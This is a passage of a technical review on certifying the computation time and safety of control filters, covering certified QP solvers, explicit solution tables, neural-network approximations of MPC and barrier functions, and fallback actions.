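For the robot near the wall, a cap of 20 dual gradient iterations guarantees only that the solver stops. If the designer also knows the convergence rate and the highest speed the policy can propose, they can show that 20 iterations leave a violation of at most 0.012 m/s, which makes the cap an iteration bound.

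*Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2026) converts operations to seconds by dividing the total number of operations by the average number the processor performs per second. An average speed doesn't bound the slowest run, so the result is an approximation. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) points out that caches, pipelines and multithreading make a program's running time depend on what the processor did before it. The paper describes two standard ways to find the worst case. Static analysis uses the program code and a model of the hardware to compute a guaranteed bound, but the bound is often loose, and a good hardware model takes a lot of work. Measurement gives exact times for the inputs the engineer tries, but no guarantee for other inputs.

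### First-order methods

The number of iterations a first-order method needs depends on how fast it converges and how far from the solution it starts, and both depend on the problem's data. Suppose the robot's solver starts from zero multipliers and has to bring the violation below 0.001 m/s at any distance from the wall. If each iteration removes 20% of the violation and the policy proposes at most 1 m/s, 31 iterations are enough. If the policy can propose 10 m/s, the bound rises to 42. If the limit stays at 1 m/s but poor scaling means each iteration removes only 2% of the violation, the bound is 342.

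A designer can calculate a bound on the solving time once, before deployment, if the cost and constraint matrices never change. But in many barrier-function filters, the constraint rows depend on the state, and convergence slows as a row shrinks. If the row can shrink towards zero, as it did for Brunke and colleagues' quadrotor, no finite number of iterations is enough in every state. Rescaling the row solves this problem for a single constraint but does not help when constraints are nearly parallel.

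### Certifying an active-set solver

Active-set methods can take exponentially many iterations in the worst case, but most real problems need few, and a designer can sometimes compute the exact maximum offline. To do this, the matrices in the objective and constraints must be constant. The constraint limits and the linear part of the objective may vary, but only linearly with a set of *parameters*, such as the state and the nominal action.

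*A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* presents a method that computes the sequence of linear systems the solver will solve for every parameter value of interest. The parameter values fall into regions, and the solver makes the same decisions for every value in a region.

The robot in the corner has four parameters: its distances from the two walls and the two speeds that the policy proposes. A dual active-set solver that always adds the most violated constraint can do only five things:

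- add nothing;
- add only the first wall;
- add only the second wall;
- add the first wall, then the second;
- add the second wall, then the first.

The longest run therefore adds two constraints, however many different problems the robot meets.

Arnström and colleagues extend this from iterations to time. They prove that all problems in a region take the same time on a given processor, so an engineer can run one problem from each region on the real hardware and use the longest time as the bound. For the corner, five measurements would be enough. The result is exact, but it assumes nothing interrupts the solver and every solve starts from a known processor state. On simple processors, the engineer can meet the second condition by clearing the caches and the pipeline before each solve. Starting from a state at least as slow as any in operation also works.

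In *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC* (2026), Wikner, Arnström and Axehill apply this method to a 29-gram drone that solves an MPC problem 500 times a second on a 168 MHz microcontroller, so each solve has to finish within 2 ms. The problem has 12 state variables, four inputs and a 15-step plan.

The researchers first considered a box of states somewhat larger than the range they had recorded in a test flight. The analysis produced about 1.18 million problems to time, and the dual active-set solver, DAQP, missed the deadline on some of them. When the researchers instead timed the same number of randomly chosen states, they did not find the worst case, and DAQP seemed fast enough. Random testing can therefore give false confidence even with a million samples.

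Many states in the box combine positions, speeds and angles that never occur together in flight. The researchers replaced it with a rotated box fitted to recorded flight data, then made it five times as wide in every direction. The longest solve in this set took 1.375 ms, which meets the deadline. When they tuned the controller more aggressively, lowering the penalty on control inputs from 900 to 100, the analysis found states in which the solver would miss the deadline, even without enlarging the box. With a penalty of 50, the real drone visibly missed deadlines during a descent and dropped below its intended height.

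This is good evidence that the method can reject a bad design before flight, but 1.375 ms is not a strict guarantee. The drone runs a real-time operating system, so the researchers relaxed some assumptions about the processor, and they did not account for the microcontroller's limited numerical precision. A gust could also push the drone into a state outside the certified set. The analysis assumes a known starting working set, so the solver had to start from an empty one in every period and could not use warm starts.

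The method works for linear MPC and simple barrier filters like the one in the corner, but not for the filter of Yun and colleagues, whose constraint matrix changes every period.

### EIQP and the homogeneous formulation

*EIQP* describes an interior-point solver whose iteration count depends only on the size of the problem and the chosen accuracy, so the constraints can change from one period to the next without affecting it. The solver also detects within the same number of iterations when no feasible action exists.

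It takes a convex QP in the form

minimize ½zᵀQz + cᵀz over z, subject to Az ≥ b and z ≥ 0.

A safety filter fits this form once the designer shifts each actuator's range to start at zero. Let x contain the unknowns z and the multipliers of the rows of A. The KKT conditions then become

s = Mx + q, with x ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and xᵢsᵢ = 0 for every i,

where M and q contain the problem data. If the QP is infeasible, no x satisfies these conditions, and an ordinary solver may run on without converging to anything. The *homogeneous formulation* avoids this by adding two nonnegative numbers, τ and κ:

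s = Mx + qτ, κ = −xᵀMx/τ − qᵀx, xᵢsᵢ = 0 and τκ = 0.

The solver can always approach a solution of this enlarged problem. Because τκ = 0, at most one of τ and κ is positive in the limit. If τ is positive, dividing the first equation by τ recovers the original conditions, so x/τ contains the action. If κ is positive, the QP is infeasible and x is a proof of this.

The solver runs as follows:

1. Divide M and q by a scale factor σ, chosen so that the initial error is at most n + 1. Here n is the number of unknowns plus the number of rows of A.
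2. Set every entry of x and s, and both τ and κ, to 1. This needs no feasible starting action.
3. Solve one linear system for the Newton step and take the full step.
4. Repeat step 3 until N steps are complete. If τ < κ, report that the problem is infeasible. Otherwise return z/τ.

Each step multiplies the error in the equations, and also the sum of the products that should be zero, by exactly

1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1).

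The constant is just below √2 − 1. Below that value, the proof shows that a full step keeps every entry positive, so the solver never has to search for a safe step length. Both quantities start at n + 1 or less, and the solver reduces them to the accuracy ε in

N = log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1))

steps, rounded up.

For n = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each step multiplies the error by about 0.959, and N is 438. The robot's problem, with one unknown and one wall, takes 55 steps to find the smaller of 1 and 2h. A program with n = 312, about the size of Yun and colleagues' largest quadrotor program, takes 826 steps.

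Most interior-point software instead uses Mehrotra's predictor-corrector method, which probably needs fewer than 50 iterations but has no general convergence proof and diverges on some problems. For n = 100, the certified method takes 438 iterations, about nine times Mehrotra's 50. Each iteration solves a linear system with 101 unknowns, which takes about 690,000 operations, so 438 iterations take about 300 million. A processor that averages a billion operations per second would need 0.3 seconds, compared with about 0.035 seconds for 50 iterations of the same size.

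### How EIQP performed

*EIQP* detected all 600 random infeasible problems in tests. MATLAB's standard solver missed many, and OSQP missed some even with a limit of 500,000 iterations and a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. However, the theorem behind EIQP's infeasibility check describes what the iterations converge to, so comparing τ and κ after N steps could still give the wrong answer for a problem that is only just infeasible.

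Another test applied MPC to a model of the AFTI-16, an experimental F-16 fighter, with a control period of 50 ms and ε = 10⁻⁸. The solver ran on a desktop computer.

| Steps in the plan | Time per solve | Average constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 ms | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 ms | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 ms | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 ms | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 ms | 0.0103 |

The solver met its deadline and accuracy target with a 20-step plan, but the average violation was 90,000 times ε. The researchers attribute the violations to ill-conditioning in the longer problems and say that a smaller ε removes them but increases the solving time.

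The scaling shows how such a gap can arise. The certified error belongs to the scaled, enlarged problem. To recover the action, the solver divides by τ, and to recover the original constraints it multiplies by σ. A constraint of the real problem can therefore be off by as much as

σε/τ,

which is large if σ is large or τ is small. A designer who wants to tighten the constraints by the right amount has to bound this quantity, and the iteration formula doesn't do that.

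The time limit is also less well supported than the iteration count. The number of steps is exact, and the researchers solve each linear system with a direct method because an iterative one would take an unpredictable number of operations. But they obtain the time by running the program. For a small barrier-function QP in a simulated cruise control, a solve took 0.065 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.008 ms. They state that the solver is certain to finish within 0.075 ms, which is little more than one standard deviation above the average. A system that depends on this limit would need a worst-case timing analysis of the processor. The certificate in *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n^3) Time Complexity* (Wu and Braatz, 2025) explicitly assumes hardware with predictable timing.

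On this small problem, the solver with the certificate was no slower than MATLAB's active-set and interior-point solvers, which took 0.30 and 0.36 ms on average and had far more variable solving times.

### Narrowing the speed gap

The same group has since developed faster solvers, mostly for *box-constrained* QPs, whose only constraints are a lower and an upper limit on each unknown. The centre of the box is always feasible, so the solver can start there and does not need the homogeneous formulation.

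Wu and Braatz reduce the computation in each iteration by making small corrections to an earlier matrix inverse instead of solving a new linear system. They prove an upper limit on the total number of corrections, so the computation for the whole solve grows as n³, where n is the number of unknowns. This is the same rate as for a single linear system, compared with n³·⁵ for EIQP. Doubling the number of unknowns therefore multiplies the computation by 8 instead of about 11.

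Allowing violations and adding a penalty of ρ per unit of violation turns a general QP into a box-constrained one. This returns the exact solution only if ρ is at least as large as every multiplier. For the robot at h = 0.1 m, the multiplier is 0.8. With ρ = 1 the solver returns the correct 0.2 m/s, but with ρ = 0.5 it returns 0.5 m/s. If the policy outputs 10 m/s, the multiplier is 9.8, and even ρ = 5 lets the robot drive at 5 m/s. A safety filter that uses this conversion therefore needs a limit on the nominal action.

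In *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, Wu, Che and colleagues (2025) reduce the usual number of iterations with a solver that adjusts its step length as it goes and stops as soon as it reaches the target accuracy. They compared it with the group's first certified solver on an MPC problem with 40 unknowns, for a model of shallow-water waves.

| | First certified solver | Predictor-corrector |
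|---|---|---|
| Iterations, average | 202 | 29 |
| Linear systems per iteration | 1 | 2 |
| Time, average | 3.4 ms | 0.66 ms |
| Iterations, certified maximum | 202 | 343 |

The new solver is five times faster on average, but its guarantee is worse. The bound of 343 iterations comes from the published formula, while the paper's own results list 271. At the measured time per iteration, 343 iterations would take about 7.7 ms, more than twice as long as the first solver. A designer who relied on this bound would need a longer control period, although the processor would be free for other tasks most of the time. The true worst case is probably much closer to 29 iterations than to 343, because the count varied little between solves and the researchers consider their proof conservative, but nobody has proved a tighter bound.

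Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this solver to nonlinear MPC with limits on the states. They acknowledge that EIQP's certificate for general QPs brings "a notable loss in practical speed". They fit a linear model to data from the machine, then penalize any difference between the plan and the model instead of requiring the plan to follow it. The only constraints left are the limits on each action and state, so the problem always has a solution. The linear system in each iteration has only as many unknowns as the plan has actions.

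The planned states obey their limits exactly, but the machine may not follow the planned states. According to the paper, relaxing the model is equivalent to softening the limits on the states. This is a serious drawback for a safety filter, because the certificate then guarantees a prompt answer to a problem that no longer enforces the safety constraints.

### Closed-form filters

A filter that computes its answer from a formula has no iterations to bound. With one constraint, a simple formula is enough if the actuators have no limits. If they do, the filter can use the breakpoint algorithm of Autenrieb and colleagues. Formulas also exist for two barrier constraints.

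*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a filter for many constraints that act along only a few directions. If a robot has ten obstacles ahead and ten behind, each one limits the same speed. The filter clips the nominal speed to the range between the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. The problem is infeasible exactly when that lower limit exceeds that upper limit. For linear systems with linear safety limits, a linear program solved before deployment can prove that this never happens in the protected set.

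With several actuators, the filter clips the action along each direction. The directions must be linearly independent, so a robot moving on a floor can have at most two. A rectangular room meets this condition, but adding a slanted wall would introduce a third direction and break it. If the two directions are not at right angles, clipping still gives a safe action, but it gives the closest safe action only if the designer changes how the cost measures distance.

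*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) handles an arbitrary set of constraints by dividing the states into regions according to which constraints are active. Each region has its own formula for the action. The controller can check whether the formula still applies by confirming that its multipliers are nonnegative and that the action satisfies all the other constraints.

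The number of possible regions grows very quickly with the number of constraints. Two walls give four combinations of active constraints. The largest quadrotor program of Yun and colleagues has 312 rows and four unknowns, so at most four independent constraints can be active at once, which still allows about 392 million combinations. To avoid searching through them, the controller of Mestres and colleagues keeps using the current formula until the check fails, then calls an ordinary QP solver to find the new region.

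Like a warm start, this saves computation on average but hardly changes the worst case, because the controller still needs a full solve whenever the set of active constraints changes.

### A solution table on a motor drive

If the matrices are constant, a designer can compute all the regions offline and store them with their formulas. In MPC, engineers call this *explicit MPC*. At run time, the controller only finds the right region and evaluates a linear formula. The table for the robot has two entries: u = v if v ≤ 2h, and u = 2h otherwise.

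Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, tested such a table at Bosch on a real electric motor. The filter had to keep two motor currents within their limits by correcting two voltages every 150 µs. The researchers first computed the largest set of currents from which the motor can always stay within its limits. Their barrier function h is 1 at the centre of this set and 0 on its boundary, and the filter requires

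h(next) ≥ (1 − s)h.

The wall example uses the same rule with s = 0.02. The researchers tried values of s between 0.2 and 1 on the motor. A small s makes the filter intervene early and gently, while s = 1 lets the currents go straight to the boundary.

The complete solution had 127 regions. The average evaluation took between 14.5 and 23.7 µs, depending on s, and the worst case over all regions was 28.04 µs. That leaves about 122 µs of each period for reading the sensors and driving the motor. The worst case is less than twice the average, a much smaller gap than for the iterative solvers above.

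But the motor has only two state variables. For a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, the researchers stopped the standard computation of the largest safe set after 24 hours. They would have needed that set before they could start on a table. Instead, they used a simpler approximation of the set, which took about one second to compute, and solved a QP with 55 unknowns in every period. The solves took 3.4 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 ms. These times are well within the 100 ms period, but they are measurements and don't provide a worst-case bound.

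The table can also outgrow the available memory. In a 20-step plan for a quadrotor with four inputs, each of the 80 planned inputs can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, combinations. Most of them never occur, but as Arnström and colleagues note, explicit MPC quickly needs more memory than embedded hardware has. Tables therefore suit small, fast systems such as motor drives, but not most robots.

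### Is an iteration cap "cheating"?

Nearly every QP solver lets the user set a maximum number of iterations. *EIQP* calls it "cheating" to present this limit as an execution-time certificate, because the solver may return much less accurate answers in some periods than in others. It also argues that the safety and stability proofs for MPC and barrier-function filters assume an exact solution in every period.

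The second claim is too strong, because neither safety result below requires the action closest to the nominal one. The barrier theorem, as Mestres and colleagues restate it, requires only that the action satisfy the constraint and be locally Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a limited rate as the state changes. Mousavi and colleagues rely on the same condition and add the actuator limits. Stability proofs for suboptimal MPC likewise do not require the best plan.

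An iteration cap is a sound safety measure for a solver that keeps every iterate feasible, such as REAP or a primal active-set method with a known safe start. The designer only has to certify that the first feasible action is ready in time. However, a solver that stops at different iterations in similar states can make the action jump, which breaks the Lipschitz condition. A proof for a sampled controller, which holds each action for a full period, can omit that condition.

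The objection is correct for dual, splitting and infeasible-start methods, because they may reach the cap with an unsafe action. Stopping early can also hurt performance with any method. The solver may need more iterations than usual when a car or drone turns sharply, and if it stops too soon, even a feasible action may be too cautious to keep the vehicle on course.

A cap works as a certificate if the designer can prove how much error remains when the solver reaches it. By EIQP's formula, for example, stopping after 219 of the 438 steps when n = 100 leaves an error of at most 0.01 in the scaled problem, instead of 10⁻⁶. If the designer can also bound σ/τ, the right margin makes this early result safe.

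Running the full 438 steps also requires a margin, because EIQP approaches feasibility only in the limit and stops with a small error. With either step count, the controller can check the returned action against every original constraint, which takes very little time compared with the solve.

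## What is left of the guarantee when a neural network replaces the solver?

An engineer can solve the safety filter's optimization problem offline for many states, train a neural network on the solutions, and run the network on the machine. A network of fixed size does the same number of multiplications for every input, so the engineer does not need to prove a worst-case iteration count. This *learned approximation* is fast, but its answers contain errors that training does not bound. The effect of an error depends on which part of the layer the network replaces.

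| What the network predicts | What still runs in each period | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|
| the action or the plan | nothing else | an unsafe action |
| a starting point | the original solver | a slower solve |
| the barrier function | a smaller program | a safety constraint in the wrong place |

### A learned starting point

If the network only supplies the solver's starting point, the guarantee still comes from the solver. In Chen and colleagues' MPC solver, for example, a network predicts an initial plan and a primal active-set method makes it feasible.

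Predicting the multiplier with a network helps most when the previous solution is useless as a starting point. If an obstacle appears 3 cm ahead of the robot, the dual gradient method with 20% steps needs 31 iterations to bring the residual below 0.001 m/s when it starts from zero multipliers. If a network predicts the multiplier to within 0.05, 18 iterations are enough, but the designer can only rely on 18 if the network always achieves that accuracy. A predicted multiplier of 5 would take 38 iterations to correct, and stopping early could make the robot reverse at high speed. Clipping the prediction to between 0 and 1, which covers every correct multiplier when the policy proposes at most 1 m/s, brings the worst case back to 31. The control period still has to allow for the longest solve, as it does with a warm start.

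### Why a low average error is not enough

Replacing the solver entirely saves more time. In the wall example the exact filter is

u = v − max(0, v − 2h),

which a network with a single ReLU neuron can represent exactly, since such a neuron outputs the larger of zero and its input. But training only looks for weights that make the average error over the samples small.

Suppose the training data is spread evenly over distances of up to one metre from the wall, and the speed the network outputs is exact except in the last centimetre, where it is 0.1 m/s too high. The average error is 0.001 m/s, but the robot hits the wall at 0.1 m/s. The last centimetre supplies only 1% of the training data, yet the robot reaches it within about two seconds.

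*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) reports the average and largest errors of a network that controls a simulated chemical reactor. Over 16,000 test evaluations, the largest error was 18 times the average. The largest error on the 6.4 million training points was 29 times the test average.

Errors can be much larger where the exact action jumps. A car heading straight for an obstacle might have to swerve left or right, depending on a tiny difference in its position. A network's output normally changes continuously, so somewhere near the jump it is wrong by at least half the size of the jump, and it may steer the car straight ahead. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) gives this as a reason not to learn a safety filter's action directly.

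### Designing for a stated error

Hertneck, Köhler, Trimpe and Allgöwer published an early method for learned MPC with guarantees in 2018. According to Alsmeier and colleagues, it has three steps:

1. Choose an error bound ε and design an MPC controller that stays safe even if every action is wrong by up to ε.
2. Train a network to imitate this controller.
3. Test on random samples whether the network's error stays below ε. If it doesn't, generate more data and train again.

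Step 1 uses constraint tightening. For the robot, with ε = 0.01 m/s, the network learns the limit 2h − 0.01, and the robot ends up within 1 cm of the wall without touching it.

For a plan, the effect of the error builds up. Suppose a unit change in the action changes the next state by at most L_u, and a unit change in the present state changes the next one by at most L_x. After n periods, the machine can be off its plan by

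L_u ε (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹).

The designer subtracts this distance from the state limits at step n. Alsmeier and colleagues' second example is a drone moving vertically, for which they allow an error of 3 newtons in a thrust range of 60 newtons. By the end of a 30-step plan, the margins take up 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the permitted speed range.

A smaller ε avoids this loss but is harder to achieve. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) allows an error of only 0.00026 for actions between −2 and 2, in a system with two state variables. The tightening removed almost none of the states from which a plan exists. But even with eight hidden layers and 6 million samples, the network did not stay within the bound from every starting state.

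### A statistical bound from samples

Yu and colleagues simulated 100,000 random starts and compared the network's plan with the exact one at every step. For 90.95% of the starts, the error stayed within ε until the machine reached its terminal set.

The true share could be lower if the sample was lucky. The 2018 method allows for this with Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − η, the true share is at least

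observed share − √(ln(2/η) / 2n),

where n is the number of samples. For η = 0.00001 the allowance is 0.8 percentage points, which gives 90.17%. Yu and colleagues use an inequality that also takes the sample's variance into account, and get 90.47%.

The formula does not contain the number of state variables, so the method also suits large systems. But the method leaves nearly a tenth of the starts without a guarantee. Yu and colleagues then ran 500,000 further random starts and saw no constraint violation, which suggests that the error bound is much stricter than safety requires. On their own, these independent runs show at the same confidence level that fewer than 1 start in 43,000 leads to a violation. The network took 0.028 ms on average, and the exact controller took 74 times as long.

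All these percentages are for starts drawn at random. A safety filter's input also includes the nominal action, which the policy chooses. A policy trained through the network may learn to propose the actions that the network wrongly lets through, just as it can exploit a truncated solver. Those actions could then be common in use even if they are very rare in a random sample.

### Bounds that cover every state

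Alsmeier and colleagues replace the random test with a bound for all states. Suppose the exact action changes by at most L_MPC per unit of state and the network's output by at most L_NN. If the error at the training points is at most ε_D, and every state is within a distance δ of one of them, the error anywhere is at most

ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN) δ.

For the robot with a constant proposal of 1 m/s, L_MPC is 2. If L_NN is 2.5 and ε_D is 0.001 m/s, a bound of 0.01 m/s requires δ = 2 mm, which means one sample every 4 mm, or 250 per metre.

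The reactor has four state variables. Its network could be wrong by up to 0.05, a tenth of the action's range, and this took 6.4 million samples at a spacing of δ = 0.006. At the same spacing relative to the limits, a system with twelve state variables, like the small drone in the previous section, would need the cube of that number, about 2.6 × 10²⁰, which is more than any computer could generate.

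The learned controller violated no constraints in 100 simulated runs, and its largest error was 0.0009. The average computing time fell from 20.7 ms to 0.59 ms, and the longest from 85.8 ms to 1.85 ms.

The weakest part of this certificate is L_MPC. During training, the researchers limited the network's weights so that L_NN was provably below 3.5, but they only estimated L_MPC, from 10,000 points. If the exact controller is steeper than that estimate somewhere between the points, the bound is wrong. The theorem also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same smooth region of the controller as the state, and spacing the training points evenly does not ensure this.

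For linear MPC with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, a designer can in principle find the largest error exactly. The exact controller and a ReLU network are then both made of linear pieces, so within any region where both are linear, the error is largest at a corner. Suppose training gave the robot's neuron a weight of 0.98 instead of 1:

u = v − 0.98 max(0, v − 2h).

For proposals up to 1 m/s, the error is largest at v = 1 and h = 0, where it is 0.02 m/s. A margin of 0.0204 m/s keeps the robot off the wall, by the same calculation as for a truncated solve. If the policy proposes 10 m/s, the error is 0.2 m/s, so the result holds only for the range of inputs the designer checked.

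The number of regions grows very quickly with the number of neurons and state variables. Alsmeier and colleagues mention earlier work that avoids listing the regions by using semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimization, to bound the worst-case difference between a network and an MPC controller.

### Checking each output

The controller can also check each of the network's answers against the constraints, as it can a solver's. For MPC, this requires the network to output a whole plan. An answer that passes is as safe as one from a solver, so the designer needs no error bound and no assumption about which states the machine will encounter. As the number of state variables increases, the computation needed for the check also grows far more slowly than the number of samples needed to cover the possible states.

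Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Hose, Köhler, Zeilinger and Trimpe that works this way, but caution that online checks can add computation or reduce performance. If the answer fails the check, the controller needs a backup, such as the shifted plan. Failures may be common near a constraint, where even a small error can make the answer infeasible, but training the network on tightened constraints makes them rarer. A projection layer such as Πnet could correct the answer instead, but that brings back an iterative solver.

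### Bosch's learned barrier function

The online check requires the exact constraints. When a network learns the barrier function, the controller has only an approximate constraint to check against.

Wabersich and colleagues, who built the solution table for the Bosch motor, also tried a learned barrier function on a simulated car with six state variables and one action. The car drove at 30 km/h with a constant, unsafe steering command, and the filter had to keep the car's sideways offset within 0.3 m. The safe set contains every state from which a feasible 80-step plan exists, so the exact filter optimizes over 80 steps in each 50 ms control period.

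The barrier function is h(x) = 1 − c(x), where c(x) is the factor by which the safe set must grow or shrink to put x on its boundary. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on a million samples of h. Using the network's value for h, the filter searches a grid of 128 steering commands for one that is close to the nominal command and meets the same condition as in the motor's filter. It no longer needs a plan.

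The exact filter took 5.95 ms per step and the learned one 5.47 ms, a difference that hardly matters in a 50 ms period. The network's more useful advantage is that it does the same amount of work in every period, with no iterations, warm start or procedure for recovering from a failed solve. It can also evaluate all 128 candidates as one batch on parallel hardware, which the researchers report makes each evaluation 128 times faster than an exact one. This suits a single actuator, but four actuators with 128 values each would have 268 million candidate combinations.

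With the exact barrier function, a car that starts in the safe set never leaves it. If the learned function is wrong by at most e everywhere, the true h can fall to −e, because the filter keeps only the learned value at zero or above. For e = 0.01, the state stays within a safe set enlarged by 1%, and the offset can reach 0.303 m. This is guaranteed only if the filter always finds a permitted command, which is no longer certain once the car is outside the true safe set.

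Wabersich and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee as convergence to an e-neighbourhood of the safe set. They say that one can certify e in practice by limiting the network's rate of change and checking the network on a fine grid. They report no value of e for the car's network and say that the formal safety guarantee still belongs to the exact filter.

### How large is the neighbourhood?

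The convergence result comes from *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (Didier, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022). It uses a function P(x), the smallest weighted total constraint violation of any plan that starts from x, which is zero in the safe set and positive outside. The original method solves one optimization problem to compute P and another to find the action. The 2022 version trains a neural network to approximate P, then chooses the action that most reduces this approximation in one step.

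1. An error of up to e in the present state and another in the next state can make the largest reduction in the learned P smaller than the true one by 2e.
2. When the machine carries out the chosen action, the same two errors can make the true reduction smaller than the learned one by a further 2e.

If the exact method reduces P by at least ρ(r) at a distance r from the safe set, the learned one reduces it by at least

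ρ(r) − 4e.

Far from the safe set this is positive, so the machine moves back towards it. Closer in, where ρ(r) is below 4e, the theorem no longer guarantees progress. The size of the neighbourhood therefore depends on ρ as well as e. If ρ(r) = 0.1r, the theorem guarantees progress only beyond r = 40e, so the term "e-neighbourhood" can considerably understate the neighbourhood's size.

Didier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with four state variables, using 10.9 million samples. The average solving time fell from 176.5 ms to 3.0 ms, a factor of 58. That version used a hand-tuned reduction in P, for which the theorem does not guarantee that a permitted action exists. The version that the theorem covers took 4.6 ms with a network of the same size, 39 times faster than the exact filter. The car's control period was 50 ms, so the exact filter was too slow on average, while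 both learned versions ran within the period.

The theorem assumes a bound on the worst error, but the researchers measured the average error over the training data. Networks with a larger average error left the car farther from its limits, and when the error was large enough, the car no longer returned to them.

Didier and Zeilinger later extended the theory to outside disturbances. They also changed the function inside the safe set, where P had been zero everywhere and any small error could make the filter intervene unnecessarily.

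### State-action barrier functions

A learned barrier function can make the remaining program harder to solve, because the filter must find an action whose next state has a safe value under a complicated network. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* by learning a function Q(x, u) of the state and action that equals the barrier value of the next state. In their convention, a value of zero or less is safe.

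The networks take only the state as input and output the coefficients of a quadratic in u. With one actuator,

Q(x, u) = q₁(x) + q₂(x)u + q₃(x)u², with q₃ ≥ 0.

The actions with Q ≤ 0 then form a single interval, so the filter only has to clip the nominal action to that interval. With several actuators, the problem is still convex.

Let Δ be the largest error in Q. He and colleagues prove what it costs in three designs:

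- With the original constraints, the violation can reach Δ.
- If the designer learns Q for constraints tightened by λ ≥ Δ, there is no violation as long as the program stays feasible.
- If every safe state has an action that brings the exact Q down to −λ, and λ ≥ 2Δ, there is no violation and the program always stays feasible.

The last design, called contractive, requires the learned Q to be at most −λ + Δ. The action that brings the exact Q to −λ passes this test, so a permitted action exists. Any action that passes has an exact Q of at most −λ + 2Δ, which is zero or less.

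The 2023 preprint *State-action control barrier functions* tested these designs on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, from 551 starting states near the edge of the safe set. The nominal policy was a network trained to imitate MPC. The table shows the preprint's results.

| Filter | Runs without a violation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 0.02 ms |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 63.5% | 2.3 ms |
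| Quadratic Q, original constraints | 70.1% | 1.0 ms |
| Quadratic Q, tightened constraints | 98.7% | 1.0 ms |
| Quadratic Q, contractive | 100% | 0.9 ms |
| General network for Q, contractive | 96.9% | 2.1 ms |
| Exact MPC instead of policy and filter | 100% | 38.5 ms |

Without a filter, the imitation of MPC broke the constraints in more than a third of the runs, although exact MPC was safe from similar starting states. The ordinary learned barrier, which had no margin for its own errors, did not help at all. The contractive design prevented every violation and was about 43 times faster than exact MPC. The general network did worse than the quadratic, even though it can represent more functions, because the solver often returned poor solutions to the harder program.

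The 100% is a test result. With the contractive design's λ of 0.05, the theorem requires Δ to be at most 0.025, but the paper gives no value for Δ. The quadratic form may also fit the true function badly, which would make Δ larger. Didier and Zeilinger object that learning Q requires sampling actions as well as states. He et al. point out that a designer could in principle learn Q without a model of the machine, and a follow-up, *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025), addresses that case.

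### Small processors and many dimensions

The advantage usually claimed for a learned approximation, predictable timing on small hardware, depends on the size of the network. The reactor's network needs about 2,200 multiplications, which would take about 13 µs on a 168 MHz microcontroller like the small drone's, at one multiplication per clock cycle. Bosch's network needs a graphics card or similar hardware. It uses 4.2 million multiplications for a single state, which would take 25 ms at the same rate, and a batch of 128 would take more than three seconds. Its weights would also fill about 17 MB of memory.

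Even with a fixed number of operations, a network's running time can vary, as a solver's can. On the laptop that ran the reactor tests, the network's slowest evaluation took three times as long as the average. But a network is much easier to time than a solver whose iteration count varies.

An exact solver is often fast enough for a barrier-function QP with few unknowns, so a network would save little time. A network can save more in nonlinear MPC, where the learned controllers above ran 35 to 74 times faster than the exact ones. For these controllers, checking every plan online is probably the best protection, since it doesn't depend on the network's worst error.

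A learned barrier function needs an error bound because its output can't be checked this way. The coverage method could supply one, but it already took 6.4 million samples for the reactor's four state variables, and Bosch's car has six.

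## What does the machine do when no certified action arrives?

A controller that checks its actions will sometimes reject one, and the actuators still need a command at the end of the period. The command they receive in that case is the *fallback*. The right choice depends on why there is no certified action:

- The problem is infeasible, so no action satisfies every constraint.
- The solve failed. A feasible action exists, but the solver stopped with an error or returned an action that did not pass the check.
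- The solver ran out of time.

After a timeout, the solver may find an answer in the next period. After a failed solve, the controller can try a cold start or another solver. Waiting or solving again doesn't help if the problem is infeasible, so the controller must either relax the constraints or carry out a manoeuvre the designer prepared in advance. The shifted plan is a good fallback after a timeout or a failed solve, but it can't satisfy the constraints of an infeasible problem, because no plan can.

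When a solver returns no certified action, its status often doesn't show why. *ELASTIC ODYN* (Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) notes that proofs of infeasibility are numerically fragile and take a lot of computation. A solver may also take so long to detect infeasibility that the controller receives only a timeout. Morton and colleagues timed ProxQP, a solver for robotics, on infeasible problems from a simulated humanoid's controller, which had 1 ms per solve. With warm starts, ProxQP ran for 96 ms on average before it stopped. From a cold start, it took only 0.8 ms.

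A test that takes less computation is to check one action that is usually safe, such as standing still. If standing still satisfies every constraint, the problem is feasible and the failure came from the solver. If it doesn't, another action may still be feasible, so the cause is still unknown. For a filter with one constraint and a fixed range for each actuator, the exact feasibility test of Autenrieb and colleagues determines whether any action is feasible, even when standing still is not.

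### Relaxing the constraints

A designer can make the problem always solvable by adding a *slack variable* tᵢ to each constraint and a penalty to the cost:

minimize ½‖u − v‖² + Σ wᵢtᵢ over u and t, subject to Au ≤ b + t and t ≥ 0.

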